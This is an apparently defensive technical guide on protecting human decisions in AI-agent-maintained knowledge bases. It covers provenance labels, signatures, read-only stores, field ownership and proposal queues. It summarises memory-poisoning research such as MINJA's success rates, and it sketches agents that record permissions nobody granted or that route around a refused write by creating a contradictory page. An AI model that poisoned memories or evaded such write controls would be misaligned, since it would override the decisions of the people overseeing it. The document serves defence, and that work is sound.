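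A hash shows whether the text has changed, but not how much its meaning has changed. Deleting a comma breaks the match, and so does replacing "excludes" with "includes". The program can avoid some needless mismatches by standardizing spaces and line breaks before it computes the hash. The hash catches accidental changes but not forgery, because the calculation isn't secret and anyone who can edit both the rule and its record can store a new hash.

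Software can also lose the record while keeping the entry. *How Much Should an Agent Remember* (2026) describes such a case in altk-evolve, which merges the lessons agents learn. The program rebuilt each merged lesson's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of examples behind the lesson and a tag that another team relied on. The developers now test that merging preserves the support for each lesson, and the program copies verbatim any lesson that the model fails to cover. A company that adds a "verifier" field to its knowledge base needs the same kind of test, because a consolidation job written before the field existed may drop it.

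### Why "human" or "AI" is not enough

The person or AI that made a decision may not be the one that chose the words or checked them. A single label marking each entry as written by a person or by an AI can't record these differences, though it could be enough for many systems.

Suppose the finance lead tells an agent in a chat that refunds don't count as revenue from January on. The agent writes the entry, and she reads and approves it. If the label is "AI", the next clean-up job may treat her rule as one more of the agent's notes. If it is "human", a reader will assume that the words are hers. Now suppose she never reads the entry. The decision is still hers, but nobody has checked whether the agent understood it, and a "human" label would vouch for a paraphrase that may have dropped the start date. Under the definition above, the entry is human-verified only if she read it. (She may also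 have approved it without reading closely, which is a problem for the review process.)

People also write entries that aren't decisions, such as an intern's note of the number of sales staff, and the agent should be free to update them.

*Knowledge Base*, a template for rules that several agents share, uses finer labels. Each entry must give a date and one of three sources: "user override", "empirical" test or "agent inference". Only an auditor may write to the file, and only after confirming what an agent has learned. The labels separate a person's correction from an agent's guess, but they don't name the user or show whether the user saw the auditor's wording.

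He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, tested how well source labels alone stop an agent from making unsupported statements. They wrote 24 cases in which an agent is about to make a statement about itself or its user, such as "you asked me to share this information publicly". In 19 of the cases, the agent lacks proper support for the statement. A rule that checked only source labels let 18 of those through. Their own rules, which also consider the kind of evidence behind a claim, whether it has expired and who may see it, stopped all 19 and allowed the five legitimate statements. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases and used no language model, so the test confirms that the rules work as intended but doesn't show how often real agents would make these errors.

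### Pages, lines and claims

A label can apply to a whole page, a line or a single claim. The revenue page might contain a rule set by the finance lead, an introduction that an agent wrote, and a return rate of 8% that an agent took from a report. If the finance lead approves the page on 14 January, a page-level label marks all three as approved. When the agent updates the return rate in February, the page no longer matches its hash and loses the label, although the rule hasn't changed. If an agent edits pages every night, hardly any of them would keep a label for a week.

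Line-level labels need little extra work, because Git can already show who last changed each line. But whoever last changed a line isn't necessarily the source of its content. If an agent breaks the finance lead's paragraph into shorter lines, Git shows the agent as their author. A line can also mix a decision with a fact, as in "Reported revenue excludes refunds, which were 8% of sales last year". Once the agent updates the percentage, Git attributes the whole line to the agent.

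Labeling individual claims avoids both problems, but someone has to divide the text into claims. An LLM can do this, though it may separate a rule from its conditions. For example, it could split "Reported revenue excludes refunds" from "earlier reports keep their figures", and an agent might then retrieve only the first. A wiki of several hundred pages also contains thousands of claims, too many for anyone to check.

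Companies can limit the work by labelling claims only where a person has decided something. Each decision becomes a separate entry with a permanent identifier and a record like the one above, including all its conditions. The revenue page displays that entry. Page or line history is enough for the rest of the text. Maintaining several hundred decisions this way is manageable.

### Which edits should remove the label

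Models often drop labels when they rewrite text. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that ordinary summarizers lost the meaning of an "unverified" mark in 10% to 13% of outputs, and that memory compressors running on small open models lost it in 36% to 90%. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the memory systems Mem0 and LangMem turned tentative statements into confident ones in every trial, while a store of unprocessed text never did. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that consolidation can also turn a research agent's hedged finding into an unhedged one.

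The opposite error is just as serious with "human-verified", since the label may stay on words that the person never saw. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a summary may preserve information but must not raise the authority of the source. Under this principle, an agent's sentence about refunds doesn't gain the finance lead's authority just because it resembles hers. The table applies the principle to common edits.

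| Edit | Does the text stay human-verified? |
|---|---|
| Moving or reformatting it, with every word unchanged | Yes |
| Copying the whole entry to another page | Yes, as a quotation with a link to the original |
| Copying part of it | No |
| Rewording, translating or summarizing it | No |
| Merging it with another entry | No |
| Editing by a person | Only if someone with authority over the rule has checked the new wording |

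The partial copy "Reported revenue excludes refunds" loses the label because it leaves out the start date, even though every word comes from the finance lead. A full copy needs the link so that its readers can find out if she changes the rule next year.

Merging is risky even when both entries are correct. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that well-supported facts may not support the relation a model introduces when it combines them. An agent might merge the refund rule with the fact that sales staff receive a commission on revenue and conclude that refunds reduce commissions, though nobody decided that. In Veracium, the software library accompanying *Ground Truth First* (2026), text from mixed sources gets no more trust than the weaker source. By the same logic, an entry that combines the finance lead's words with an agent's should count as the agent's.

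This caution can also lead an agent to discount true corrections. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* (2026) tested what happens when a true correction arrives through a channel with a low trust rating. Capping trust by channel reduced average accuracy on contradictory information from 100% to 54%. If the finance lead's correction reaches the knowledge base in a forwarded email, the agent may likewise give it too little weight. She can solve this by confirming the correction herself, but someone has to ask her.

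Under these strict rules, an agent removes the label even when it only corrects a spelling mistake. Corrections to a few hundred short decisions should be rare enough for a person to confirm each one. If an LLM could leave the label in place whenever it judged that an edit preserved the meaning, it may well accept "revenue is net of refunds" as equivalent to the original, and nobody would look at the entry again. The LLM's judgment is still useful for deciding which changes to show the person first.

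Removing the label must not remove the original decision. Otherwise an agent could reword the refund rule one night, which would strip the label, and reverse the rule the next night because it was now an unlabelled note. The model by He and Yu avoids this by never overwriting an existing object. An agent that interprets a person's statement creates a new object of the type "memory interpretation", which points back to the statement. No later step can turn a model's guess into a record of what someone reported. For the refund rule, the finance lead's wording stays in force with its label, and the agent's version is an unverified note beside it.

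### Two systems that keep provenance

Two memory systems from 2026 build provenance into the way they store text. The first is MEMIR, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, designed to keep evidence separate from conclusions. It processes conversations as follows:

1. It groups the conversation into pages and divides them into *spans*, which preserve the original words.
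2. An LLM extracts *cues*, such as names and times, to help with searching. Each cue must point to a span.
3. An LLM writes *claims*, which are single sentences that make sense by themselves. Each must cite between one and three spans, and only claims count as facts.
4. For a question, the system searches spans, cues and claims. It replaces each result with the claims linked to it and discards results that have none.
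5. It selects a few claims and passes them to the answering model together with their spans and times. The model is told to reply "insufficient evidence" if they don't answer the question.

On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 very long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. On questions about contradictions, it scored 32.3 against 20.6 for the best competitor, a large improvement but still a low score. On LoCoMo, another long-conversation test, it led in three of the four categories when an LLM graded the answers. It fell behind on questions that require combining several facts, scoring 70.2 against 74.8.

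The questions in these benchmarks cover the content of conversations, not who had the authority to decide something. MEMIR's instructions for writing claims would even remove that information from the refund rule, because they direct the model to write the underlying fact and avoid sentences built around words like "said". "The finance lead said that reported revenue excludes refunds" would become "Reported revenue excludes refunds". A careful reader could still follow the link to her original words, but the claim itself would look like any other fact. In the paper's example of conflicting claims, an appointment moves from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m., and MEMIR correctly chooses the later version. The same preference would replace the company's refund rule with a later claim that contradicted it.

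*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) attaches provenance to every stored item: an origin, a creation time that can't change, and a pointer to the original chat or file. The origin is one of five types: scan, inference, document, dialogue or manual. In the background, the system turns chats and files into a timeline of events and a collection of documents, then links both in a graph of people and projects. To answer a question, it searches all three stores at once. The model may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to answer if those items don't support an answer.

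The collection of documents is the most suitable place for the refund rule. Zhu and Wu state that a fixed procedure builds it from the user's own notes, so it can't drift from what the user wrote. But in their overview of the same process, an LLM distils the material for this collection too, so it is unclear how closely the collection keeps to the notes' wording. The citation rule stops the model from citing a page it never opened. Zhu and Wu claim that the rule makes fabrication structurally impossible, but the model can still open the refund rule and misstate it.

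Agent Zero Memory correctly answered 95.6% of the 500 questions in the LongMemEval benchmark, 0.73 percentage points more than the next best system. That is a difference of about four questions in a single run, too few to establish which system is better. On LoCoMo it scored 93.6%, compared with 92.5% for Mem0. Zhu and Wu took the competitors' scores from published reports that used different test conditions, and scores for the same system can differ widely between reports. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Mem0 scored no higher than 76 in any LoCoMo category.

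It is also unclear whether provenance produced the high scores, because the only experiment in which Zhu and Wu removed parts of the system concerned search methods. They leave for future work how to handle several valid versions of a fact that coexist, which is the situation on the revenue page in May. A "manual" origin would show that someone entered the rule by hand, but in a knowledge base shared by a whole company, the agent also needs to know who entered it. Neither system's benchmarks included a maintenance agent that rewrites entries for months, so it is unknown how well their provenance would survive that rewriting.

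### Who made a change in Anthropic's memory

Commercial memory services record part of this information automatically. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each stored version of a memory includes a time, the type of change, a hash of the content and one of four types of "actor". The table shows how the finance lead's rule could reach the store under each type.

| Actor type | What the version identifies | How the refund rule could get there |
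|---|---|---|
| User | A human user's account | The finance lead edits the memory in Anthropic's web console |
| API key | The key that authorized the request | She fills in an internal web form, which saves all entries with one company key |
| Service account | An account for automated programs | A program imports her rule from the accounting system |
| Session | The agent's session | She tells an agent in a chat, and the agent writes it down |

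Only the edit in the console identifies the finance lead. Fifty employees may use a web form that has a single API key, the credential software uses to access a service. The form's server can identify which employee logged in, but Anthropic's record contains only the key, so the company has to store the employee's identity itself. A session ID doesn't identify the user or the key that started the session either. Someone can look up the session for more information, but the version alone doesn't show whether the finance lead dictated a rule or the agent inferred it.

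Anthropic advertises the log as a way to tell which agent and session a memory came from, and this is often enough for tracing an agent's mistakes. But the log covers less than the record for the refund rule. Even a version with the finance lead's user ID shows only that she saved the text, which may be a colleague's draft she pasted in to discuss later. The hash shows whether the text has changed since then, but the version has no fields for a verifier, a reason or a scope. The actor's ID may also refer to an account that no longer exists, so a company should keep its own list of which person held which account and role.

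### False human labels

If agents can write the label that says who made a decision, some decisions will carry a person's name without that person's knowledge. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which models that write memories recorded permissions nobody had granted, even in ordinary runs with no attack. Any program that can edit the file can also add a plain-text tag such as "user override".

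The basic safeguard is to let the server set the label. When the finance lead logs in and clicks "confirm", the server takes her identity from the login and writes it to a field that the agent can't edit. A sentence in a document that begins "the finance lead has decided" never sets this field. The origin of a text also has to be recorded when the text is written. According to the same paper, Louck has proved that once a system has blurred that origin, no defence that examines only the text's content or its chain of earlier versions is reliable.

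Digital signatures add protection against tampering with the stored records. The finance lead has a private key that only she can use, and programs have the matching public key. Her device computes the hash of the record and signs it with the private key. Any program can then use the public key to check that she signed exactly this record. Changing the wording, scope or date makes the signature invalid, and an agent can't create a new one without her private key.

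As He and Yu stress, a signature authenticates the origin of a message but doesn't make the message true. It also doesn't prove that the finance lead signed it herself, because an assistant working in her logged-in browser may be able to click "confirm" for her. Requiring confirmation on a separate device that the assistant can't control would prevent this. The signature on an old rule remains valid after she has replaced the rule, so programs have to check which record is current as well as who signed it.

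Some people deliberately plant false memories in AI agents, which is known as memory poisoning. The best-known demonstration is MINJA, an attack that needs no special access to the memory store. Its developers reported getting false entries into memory more than 95% of the time and changing the agent's later behavior in more than 70% of cases on most datasets. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about health records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with one model and 53% with another. When the memory already contained a few legitimate entries, the rates fell to under 7% and zero.

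Real knowledge bases are rarely empty, so the original figures probably overstate the danger. But the January test used only one pair of patient records and two older models. On the model where no attack succeeded, nearly all the false entries still got into memory. They didn't affect the answers in that test, but a consolidation job might later merge them with legitimate entries.

A maintenance agent mostly reads documents and the output of other programs, so it is exposed differently from a chatbot. In *MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents, false information did more damage when it came from tools or other agents than when a user entered it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents which save and retrieve memories readily perform better on long tasks but are easier to poison. To defend against such attacks, *MemLineage* (2026) combines signed labels with a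 record of which earlier entries each new one came from, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted material. It stopped every attack in three simulated workloads, though the tests followed a fixed script and attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

The security company Forcepoint has proposed storing each memory with its source, source type, risk score and a note of whether a user confirmed it. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, phrases meant to shape future behavior, such as "from now on", raise the score. If a new memory contradicts an existing one, the system holds it until the user confirms it. That would stop the sales department's guide from silently replacing the refund rule. But the refund rule applies "from January 2026 on", and most decisions are meant to shape future behavior, so genuine decisions would also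 get higher risk scores. The confirmation therefore matters more than the score, and it has to come from an authenticated person.

Showing the label to the agent may not be enough. In a simulated budget approval in *Manufactured Confidence*, agents approved too much money at a rate of 0.38 whether an inflated figure had no source, a stated source or a forged one. Adding "unverified" beside a confident statement also did little to stop them. A program outside the model therefore has to read the label and decide which edits to allow.

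## Restricting what the agent can write

Before a program can enforce the label on the refund rule, the company has to decide which entries the agent may change. An agent may propose changes to a *protected entry* but may not make them on its own. Each set of protected entries has a *steward*, the person with authority to accept or reject changes to it. The finance lead is the steward of the revenue rules.

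### Three write policies

Under the most permissive policy, the agent owns every page, as in the LLM wiki pattern. People then spend little time on upkeep. If 20 documents arrive in a day and each affects 10 to 15 pages, the agent makes 200 to 300 edits. Checking them at one minute each would take a person three to five hours. The agent finishes overnight, so colleagues have current pages in the morning.

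Under the strictest policy, the agent can only propose changes. An early-stage open-source knowledge base called vouch works this way. Its maker argues on Product Hunt that an agent that invents a fact on Monday may cite itself as the source by Wednesday. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for places such as the Advanced Photon Source, where researchers study materials with X-rays. Agents there help run the instruments, so a wrong procedure in memory could affect real equipment. An agent may propose an update to a procedure, but it should become authoritative only after testing and expert approval, and staff need a way to reverse it.

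This policy takes up people's time. *Knowledge Work PRs*, a page in an anonymous wiki, warns that proposals can arrive faster than people read them, and that people who trust an agent may approve its work without looking. The page gives no figures, but a few hundred edits a day would produce a backlog. Correct updates, such as the new number of sales staff, would also wait.

A mixed policy lets the agent edit some pages or fields directly and propose changes to the rest. Most edits then take effect immediately, but someone has to mark the protected entries, and a decision nobody marked may go unprotected. agentic-kb's *Agentic KB* describes a gradual version, in which people first do all the writing, then approve an agent's proposals, and finally review only flagged items while the agent files whatever it is confident about. Confidence is a reasonable criterion for filing facts, but it doesn't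 give the agent authority to change people's decisions.

Wikipedia has long restricted both who can run bots and who can edit certain pages. Bots have edited it since 2002, but an operator needs approval before starting one, and the bot has to follow the site's bot policy. Administrators can also protect a page so that only users with certain privileges can edit it. A company could likewise approve its maintenance agent to update figures and repair links, and separately protect the revenue rules from the agent and most employees. In March 2026, English Wikipedia also banned editors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit their own writing or translate from another language edition.

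A company can choose between these policies by comparing the expected loss from an edit with the cost of reviewing it. Let *p* be the probability that an edit is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong edit, and *r* the cost of reviewing one edit, including the delay. If reviewers catch every error, review is worthwhile when the expected loss, *pC*, is greater than *r*. Suppose that 2% of edits are wrong and a review costs €2. An error in the number of sales staff might cause €20 worth of confusion, so the expected loss is 40 cents and the agent should make the change itself. If a reversed refund rule cost €5,000 to correct, the expected loss would be €100. Even reviewers who caught only half the errors would save an average of €50 per €2 review.

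*C* depends on how easily someone can undo the change and its consequences. Restoring the revenue page takes minutes, but nobody can take back a report that the bank has already read.

| Entry | Cost of a wrong change | Can someone undo it? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, links and formatting | Minutes of searching | Yes | Agent writes |
| Number of sales staff | A wrong figure until the next update | Yes | Agent writes |
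| Refund rule | Wrong reports for months | The page, but not the reports | Agent proposes |
| Rule on who may see customer data | Disclosure of private information | No | Agent proposes |

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to enforce a policy is to tell the agent about it. Anthropic lets developers attach up to 4,096 characters of instructions to a memory store for each session. The refund rule is 91 characters long, so about 45 rules of that length would fit. A company with several hundred decisions has to refer to them by folder or label instead. General instructions also suit dreaming, since Anthropic lists "content to preserve unchanged" among the things developers can ask for. Instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, because dreaming writes a new store from its inputs instead of editing the old text line by line.

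An instruction may make most of the six losses rarer, but it can't rule any of them out, because the model has to recognize the decision, keep the instruction in its context and apply it correctly. Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction when it compacted a long session. An instruction also does little to stop an agent from saving from an old copy, because the agent doesn't know that the finance lead has changed the page since.

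Du and colleagues recommend "safety-by-construction rather than safety-by-prompting". Their example is APEXA, an assistant for analysing X-ray diffraction data. A fixed program sends each request to one of five specialist agents, and each specialist has only the tools for its own job. The agent that moves motors has no tool for destructive file writes, so it can't use one even if it misreads its prompt.

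### A separate read-only store

A company can keep its decisions in a store that the agent can read but not write to. Anthropic allows up to eight stores per session, each with its own permission, so the agent can keep its notes in a second store. The agent uses the same file tools for both, but the file system rejects any attempt to write to the read-only store, regardless of the prompt. Stores are read-write by default, so developers have to select the read-only setting. *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores* (2026), a set of personal notes on the service, calls this default a "foot-gun" because it leaves the store open to memory poisoning.

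If the refund rule is in a read-only store, the agent can't replace, shorten, merge or delete it, or save over it from an old copy. But the agent can still write a page in its own store that contradicts the rule. The reporting program therefore needs a fixed order of precedence. For example, it could take a definition from the decisions store whenever that store contains one.

An agent with read-only access to the text could still change the store through the memory service's API if it had an API key. Du and colleagues describe a similar limit in BAIT MCP, a program through which agents control instruments. It sends each command to a server that runs one operation at a time, so the server refuses an agent's command during a scan. But the server can't detect an operator who moves a motor by hand, or a second program with its own connection. A company should therefore check which credentials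 and connections its agent can use.

CARC (2026), a computing centre at the University of New Mexico, enforces some restrictions outside the agent. Its scripts can read support tickets through a proxy, a separate program that holds the real access token and blocks any request that would change a ticket. The server that searches its knowledge base has no tool for saving. When staff start the server, they choose which articles it may return, and nothing an agent sends can widen that choice.

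Read-only stores make more work for people. If the finance lead announces a new rule in a chat, the agent can't file it among the decisions, so she has to enter it herself or confirm it through a form. The revenue page also has to be split, because it contains both her rule and a return rate that the agent updates.

### Ownership of single fields

Field ownership allows the rule and the return rate to stay in one record. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many computers, uses this method because people and automated programs often change the same settings. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains how it works. The server keeps a record of the *field manager* for each field, which is the person or program that last set its value. To apply a change, a manager sends only the fields it cares about. If one of them would change a value that belongs to another manager, the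 server refuses the request and reports a *conflict*. The manager can then do one of three things:

- leave the field out of its request and give up any claim to it;
- adopt the existing value and become a joint manager;
- repeat the request with a "force" setting, which overwrites the value and transfers ownership.

On the revenue page, the finance lead would manage the wording, scope and dates of her rule, and the agent would manage the return rate. When the agent updates the rate, it sends only that field, so it can't delete the rule by failing to copy it. If the agent tries to replace, shorten, merge or delete the rule, or to save an old copy of her fields, it causes a conflict. The agent can still create a second record with its own definition of revenue, and it could change the rule's effect by editing a field it manages, such as a glossary entry for "refund".

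The force setting can defeat this protection. Kubernetes recommends that automated controllers always use it on objects they own and manage, because they may be unable to resolve conflicts. Strimzi (2026), a program that manages other software on Kubernetes, first tries each change without force. If there is a conflict, it logs the error and tries again with force, overwriting the other manager's change. The log shows the overwrite only to someone who reads it. When the server refuses a change, it lists the disputed fields and their managers in a form that programs can read (Kubernetes, 2022). Kluctl, a deployment tool, then decides for each disputed field whether to force the change or leave the field alone and warn the user. A maintenance agent could use the same list to write a proposal, but it should have no force option for protected fields.

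Field ownership also has gaps that a company would have to close in its own system. An ordinary update in Kubernetes never fails because of an ownership conflict. It changes the value and makes the updater the field's new manager, so the company would have to remove such updates from the agent's tools. Programs also supply their own manager names, so an agent could call itself "finance-lead" unless the server took its identity from the login. Ownership can also be lost when the company changes the structure of its records. If it splits a decision stored as one field into separate fields for wording, scope and dates, Kubernetes can't infer who manages the new fields, and other managers can edit them without causing a conflict. Someone would have to make the finance lead the manager of each new field.

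### Marks in the text

The Eclipse Modeling Framework (EMF) protects human edits with tags in the code. EMF generates Java code from a data model. Programmers then edit the code by hand, and run the generator again when the model changes. The generator tags every element it writes with "@generated". According to Eclipse's *JET FAQ What is JMerge?*, the generator may later update or remove only elements whose tag is intact. A programmer protects an edited element by deleting or altering its tag, usually to "@generated NOT".

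Elements without a tag are protected by default, so those that a programmer adds are safe too. In a knowledge base, the same default would protect hundreds of old decisions that nobody has labelled. It would also stop the agent from updating its own old notes until someone marked them as the agent's.

This approach fails when a programmer forgets to change the tag. In an Eclipse forum thread that Taal answered, a developer reported that his project had lost several edits because someone had changed methods without changing the tags above them. A knowledge base can prevent this by storing a hash of each entry as the agent last wrote it. If the current text doesn't match the hash, someone else has edited the entry, and the server can protect it even if nobody has labeled it.

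A mark can also protect too much. In *clause "implements" for a EMF generated class*, Merks (2010) replied to a programmer who wanted to keep one clause of his own in a generated class. Marking the whole class would have saved the clause but stopped the generator from updating the rest. Merks suggested a special tag for that clause. Merks (2014) later explained that "@generated NOT" on a class blocks all regeneration, while the same tag with a lower-case "not" blocks only part of it. People who record business decisions shouldn't have to remember this distinction.

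A mark in the text protects it only from tools that are built to recognize the mark. A forum user (Eclipse User, 2013) upgraded his software and found that it now overwrote code he had marked as his own. In a similar case, described in the thread *Custom Code Overridden* (Eclipse User, 2014), the generator's developers had switched merging off by default because they expected people to keep their own code separate from generated code. A company that replaces its maintenance agent runs the same risk if only the old agent could interpret the marks. A check on the server, however, applies to every agent that writes through that server.

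EMF also doesn't notify the programmer when a hand-written element prevents the generator from writing a new one with the same signature. The human version survives, but nobody learns that the model has changed. The finance lead's rule could go out of date in the same way if a knowledge base refused the agent's edits without telling her.

### Hash preconditions

Permissions don't prevent a person or program from overwriting its own newer work with an older copy, or from overwriting the work of someone else with the same permission. Du and colleagues consider an agent that finishes a task after an operator has corrected the shared record. They advise that every update name the version it is based on. If the record has changed since that version, the system should reject or re-evaluate the update rather than keep whichever response arrives last.

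Anthropic's hash precondition follows this principle. The program sends back the hash of the text it read, and the server rejects the update if the stored text has changed. When the agent tries to save its old copy of the revenue page at 2:20 a.m., after the finance lead has added her rule, the server returns a 409 (conflict) error and keeps her text. According to Anthropic's *Memories*, the error message doesn't contain the current text, so the program has to fetch it before trying again. The program can set the same condition on deletions.

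But the precondition only stops the agent from overwriting the page from an old copy. At 2:21 the agent rereads the page, sees the finance lead's rule, decides that the sales guide is newer and sends its version again with the new hash. The hashes now match, so the server replaces her rule. A matching hash shows that the program had fetched the current text, but not that the agent had permission to change it. Anthropic advises programs to retrieve the entry and retry, which works well when two agents are adding items to the same list. For a protected entry, an automatic retry would undo the protection within a minute, so the program should stop and file a proposal instead.

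An update sent without a hash takes effect unconditionally. Anthropic advertises that several agents can work on one store "without overwriting each other", but a program that updates the store through the API gets this protection only if it sends the hash. Agents on a company's own machines may start from old text more often because they work on a local copy of the store. By default, this copy synchronizes at most once every 15 seconds, according to *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*.

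### Append-only entries with supersession

In an append-only store, an agent can add entries but can't change or delete existing ones. To revise the refund rule, the finance lead adds a new entry that replaces it and points back to it. This is called supersession, and it keeps the old rule readable. A team could approximate this on Anthropic's service, where a request to create an entry never overwrites an existing one. The team would give the agent a tool that can only create entries, and no direct write access to the store.

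This restriction prevents five of the six losses, because the agent has no operation that could replace, shorten, merge, delete or save over the original wording. It makes the sixth more likely, because an agent that can only add entries will record the sales department's definition as a new entry next to the old one.

The pointer shows which of the two is in force only if the agent can't set it. If every new entry automatically superseded earlier ones on the same subject, the agent's entry about the sales guide would replace the refund rule, and the finance lead's wording would survive only as history. The company therefore has to grant the right to add entries separately from the right to supersede them. If the agent can only add, its entry is a note about the sales guide, and the refund rule stays in force until its steward supersedes it.

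Old entries accumulate in such a store and clutter searches. CARC keeps deprecated articles on file but leaves them out of its default search. Permission to deprecate an entry then needs the same restriction as permission to delete it, because an agent that can hide the refund rule can keep it from affecting the next report.

### Proposals on a branch or in a queue

An agent can also write its changes in a separate place, and a person then moves them into the knowledge base. In Git, this is usually a branch, a parallel version of the files that leaves the main version unchanged until someone merges the two. The separate place can also be a queue, which stores each proposal as its own record, so the finance lead can accept one and reject another from the same night.

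vouch uses a queue of files. The agent submits a claim with at least one source, and the program saves it in a folder for pending proposals. A person can list the proposals, open one, and approve it or reject it with a reason. Approval creates the permanent file. Git doesn't track the pending folder, so rejected drafts stay out of the knowledge base's history, although vouch keeps a separate record of each decision. Pending proposals also exist only on the computer where the agent filed them. If the nightly agent runs on a server, the company has to forward its proposals to the finance lead or give her access to that server. And because vouch rejects claims without a source, her own decision would need a document behind it, such as a signed memo.

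If every write has to wait for approval, none of the six losses can happen without someone's consent, including the contradictory second page, which the other mechanisms don't prevent. But the approver may still miss the contradiction, since a new page about revenue can look harmless if she doesn't have the old rule in front of her. Proposals can also go out of date while they wait. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target and change, and checking its conditions again just before the change takes effect. For the refund rule, the server could store a hash of the old wording with the proposal. If the wording has changed by the time the finance lead clicks "approve", she would have to review the proposal again.

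A queue protects entries only from operations that pass through it. In vouch, superseding a claim, archiving it and marking two claims as contradictory are logged but take effect without review. An agent with these tools could archive the refund rule without asking anyone. The approver can also be another agent that the company trusts. The project is still in alpha, so these rules may change, but for now a company should not give its maintenance agent tools that bypass the queue. In Soleri's *Knowledge Review Workflow*, anyone with write access can submit an entry for review, but only administrators can approve or reject it.

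CARC reduces the work by not reviewing the same text twice. It imports pages from its public documentation as already approved because staff reviewed them before publication. Articles based on support tickets need a separate review. Staff approved 10 of the first 11, some after corrections, and dropped the other because it stated a cause that nobody had confirmed in the ticket.

### How dreaming output takes effect

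Anthropic's dreaming job writes its results to a new store, so it resembles a branch for a whole memory store. The developer can attach the new store to future sessions or delete it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a choice between automatic updates and reviewing changes first, and Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* reported the same choice. But Anthropic's technical documentation describes no setting for automatic updates, so presumably a developer writes a program that attaches each new store without asking anyone. The developer could still go back to the original store, but nobody would have reviewed the changes.

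Such a program has to wait until the job is marked complete before attaching the new store. The store receives its identifier shortly after the job starts, and a failed or cancelled job leaves it partly filled. Attaching it too early could give agents a knowledge base without the refund rule.

The developer accepts or discards the new store as a whole. If the job has usefully merged 50 duplicates but reversed the refund rule, someone has to correct the rule in the new store before attaching it. A program can do this for all protected entries by comparing their hashes with those of the originals and restoring the original of any entry that has changed. It is simpler to keep decisions in a separate store and leave that store out of the job, since each job processes only one store. Dreaming may still save a paraphrase of the rule from past sessions in the agent's notes, but the original remains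 intact.

Anthropic suggests that developers can archive or delete the old store after switching to the new one. Archiving makes it permanently read-only. Deleting it also removes every stored version, including the finance lead's original wording, so a company that hasn't copied its decisions elsewhere should archive it.

### One refused write

Suppose the company combines field ownership, hash preconditions and a proposal queue. On the night in May when the agent reads the sales department's guide, its attempt to change the refund rule goes as follows:

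1. The agent opens the revenue page and receives the rule with its hash.
2. It concludes that the guide is more recent. It sends an update with the new wording, "Reported revenue is the total of all invoices", and the hash it has just received.
3. The server identifies the maintenance agent from its login credentials and ignores any other name in the request.
4. The server compares the hashes. They match, because nobody has edited the rule since the agent read it. With no other check, the new wording would now replace the old.
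5. The server looks up who may change the field. Only the finance lead's account, number 0417, has this right, so the server refuses the update. Its error message names the field, the steward and the queue for proposals.
6. The agent files a proposal with both wordings, the relevant sentence from the guide and the hash of the current rule. The server notifies the finance lead.
7. The agent goes back to the guide and changes the number of sales staff from 40 to 46. It manages that field, so the server accepts the change.

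In the morning, the revenue page still excludes refunds. The finance lead can read the proposal when she has time, because the old rule stays in force while it is pending.

The agent could still get around the refusal without meaning to. The company's mixed policy lets it create pages, so it might save the guide's definition on a new page called "How we calculate revenue". The server would accept that request because it changes no protected field and there is no earlier version to compare it with. To stop it, a program would have to compare the meaning of the new sentence with the recorded decisions.

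## Detecting that an edit contradicts a human decision

A program can compare each edit with the recorded human decisions and, if it finds a conflict, send the steward a *contradiction flag* before the edit takes effect. Language models make this comparison fairly well when the decision is explicit and included in their input. Finding the relevant decision is harder. Because few edits contradict a decision, even a good detector raises many false alarms.

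### From an edit to a flag

Suppose the agent's new page, "How we calculate revenue", reads: "Revenue is the total of all invoices. Commissions are a percentage of it. The department has 46 sales staff." A checking program could process the page as follows:

1. It splits the edit into claims, which are short statements that make sense by themselves. The second sentence becomes "Sales commissions are a percentage of the total of all invoices", since "it" has no meaning without the sentence before.
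2. It searches the recorded decisions for any that bear on each claim. The claims about revenue and commissions lead to the refund rule. The number of sales staff leads to no decision.
3. It compares each claim with the decisions it found, including their scope and dates.
4. It classifies the relation. The definition of revenue denies the refund rule, while commissions are outside the rule's scope.
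5. It chooses an action. Here it holds the page back and sends the finance lead both definitions.

An edit that only deletes text contains no new claims, so the program also has to list the claims that an edit removes.

Splitting text into separate facts can create contradictions that the original text doesn't contain. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to split Wikipedia passages into 89,300 short facts, then selected 1,880 that seemed to conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. Only 955 remained after people checked the facts against their source passages. The share of bad splits among all 89,300 facts is probably much lower, because a garbled fact is more likely to look like a contradiction. Since bad splits are therefore more likely to be flagged, a flag should show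 the agent's original sentence next to the extracted claim.

A program can detect a conflict and still handle it wrongly. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory system that checks for contradictions before saving anything. When it finds one, the agent chooses whether to replace the old memory, keep it, or keep both with a flag for human review. If the old memory records a human decision, the agent shouldn't have the option to replace it.

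### How an edit can relate to a decision

The table shows six ways in which a new sentence could relate to the refund rule.

| Relation | Proposed sentence | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct denial | Reported revenue is the total of all invoices. | Flag it and keep the rule in force |
| Narrowing | Reported revenue excludes refunds on online orders. | Flag it if it would replace the rule |
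| Wider scope | All revenue figures exclude refunds. | Flag it, because it would also cover commissions and the 2025 reports |
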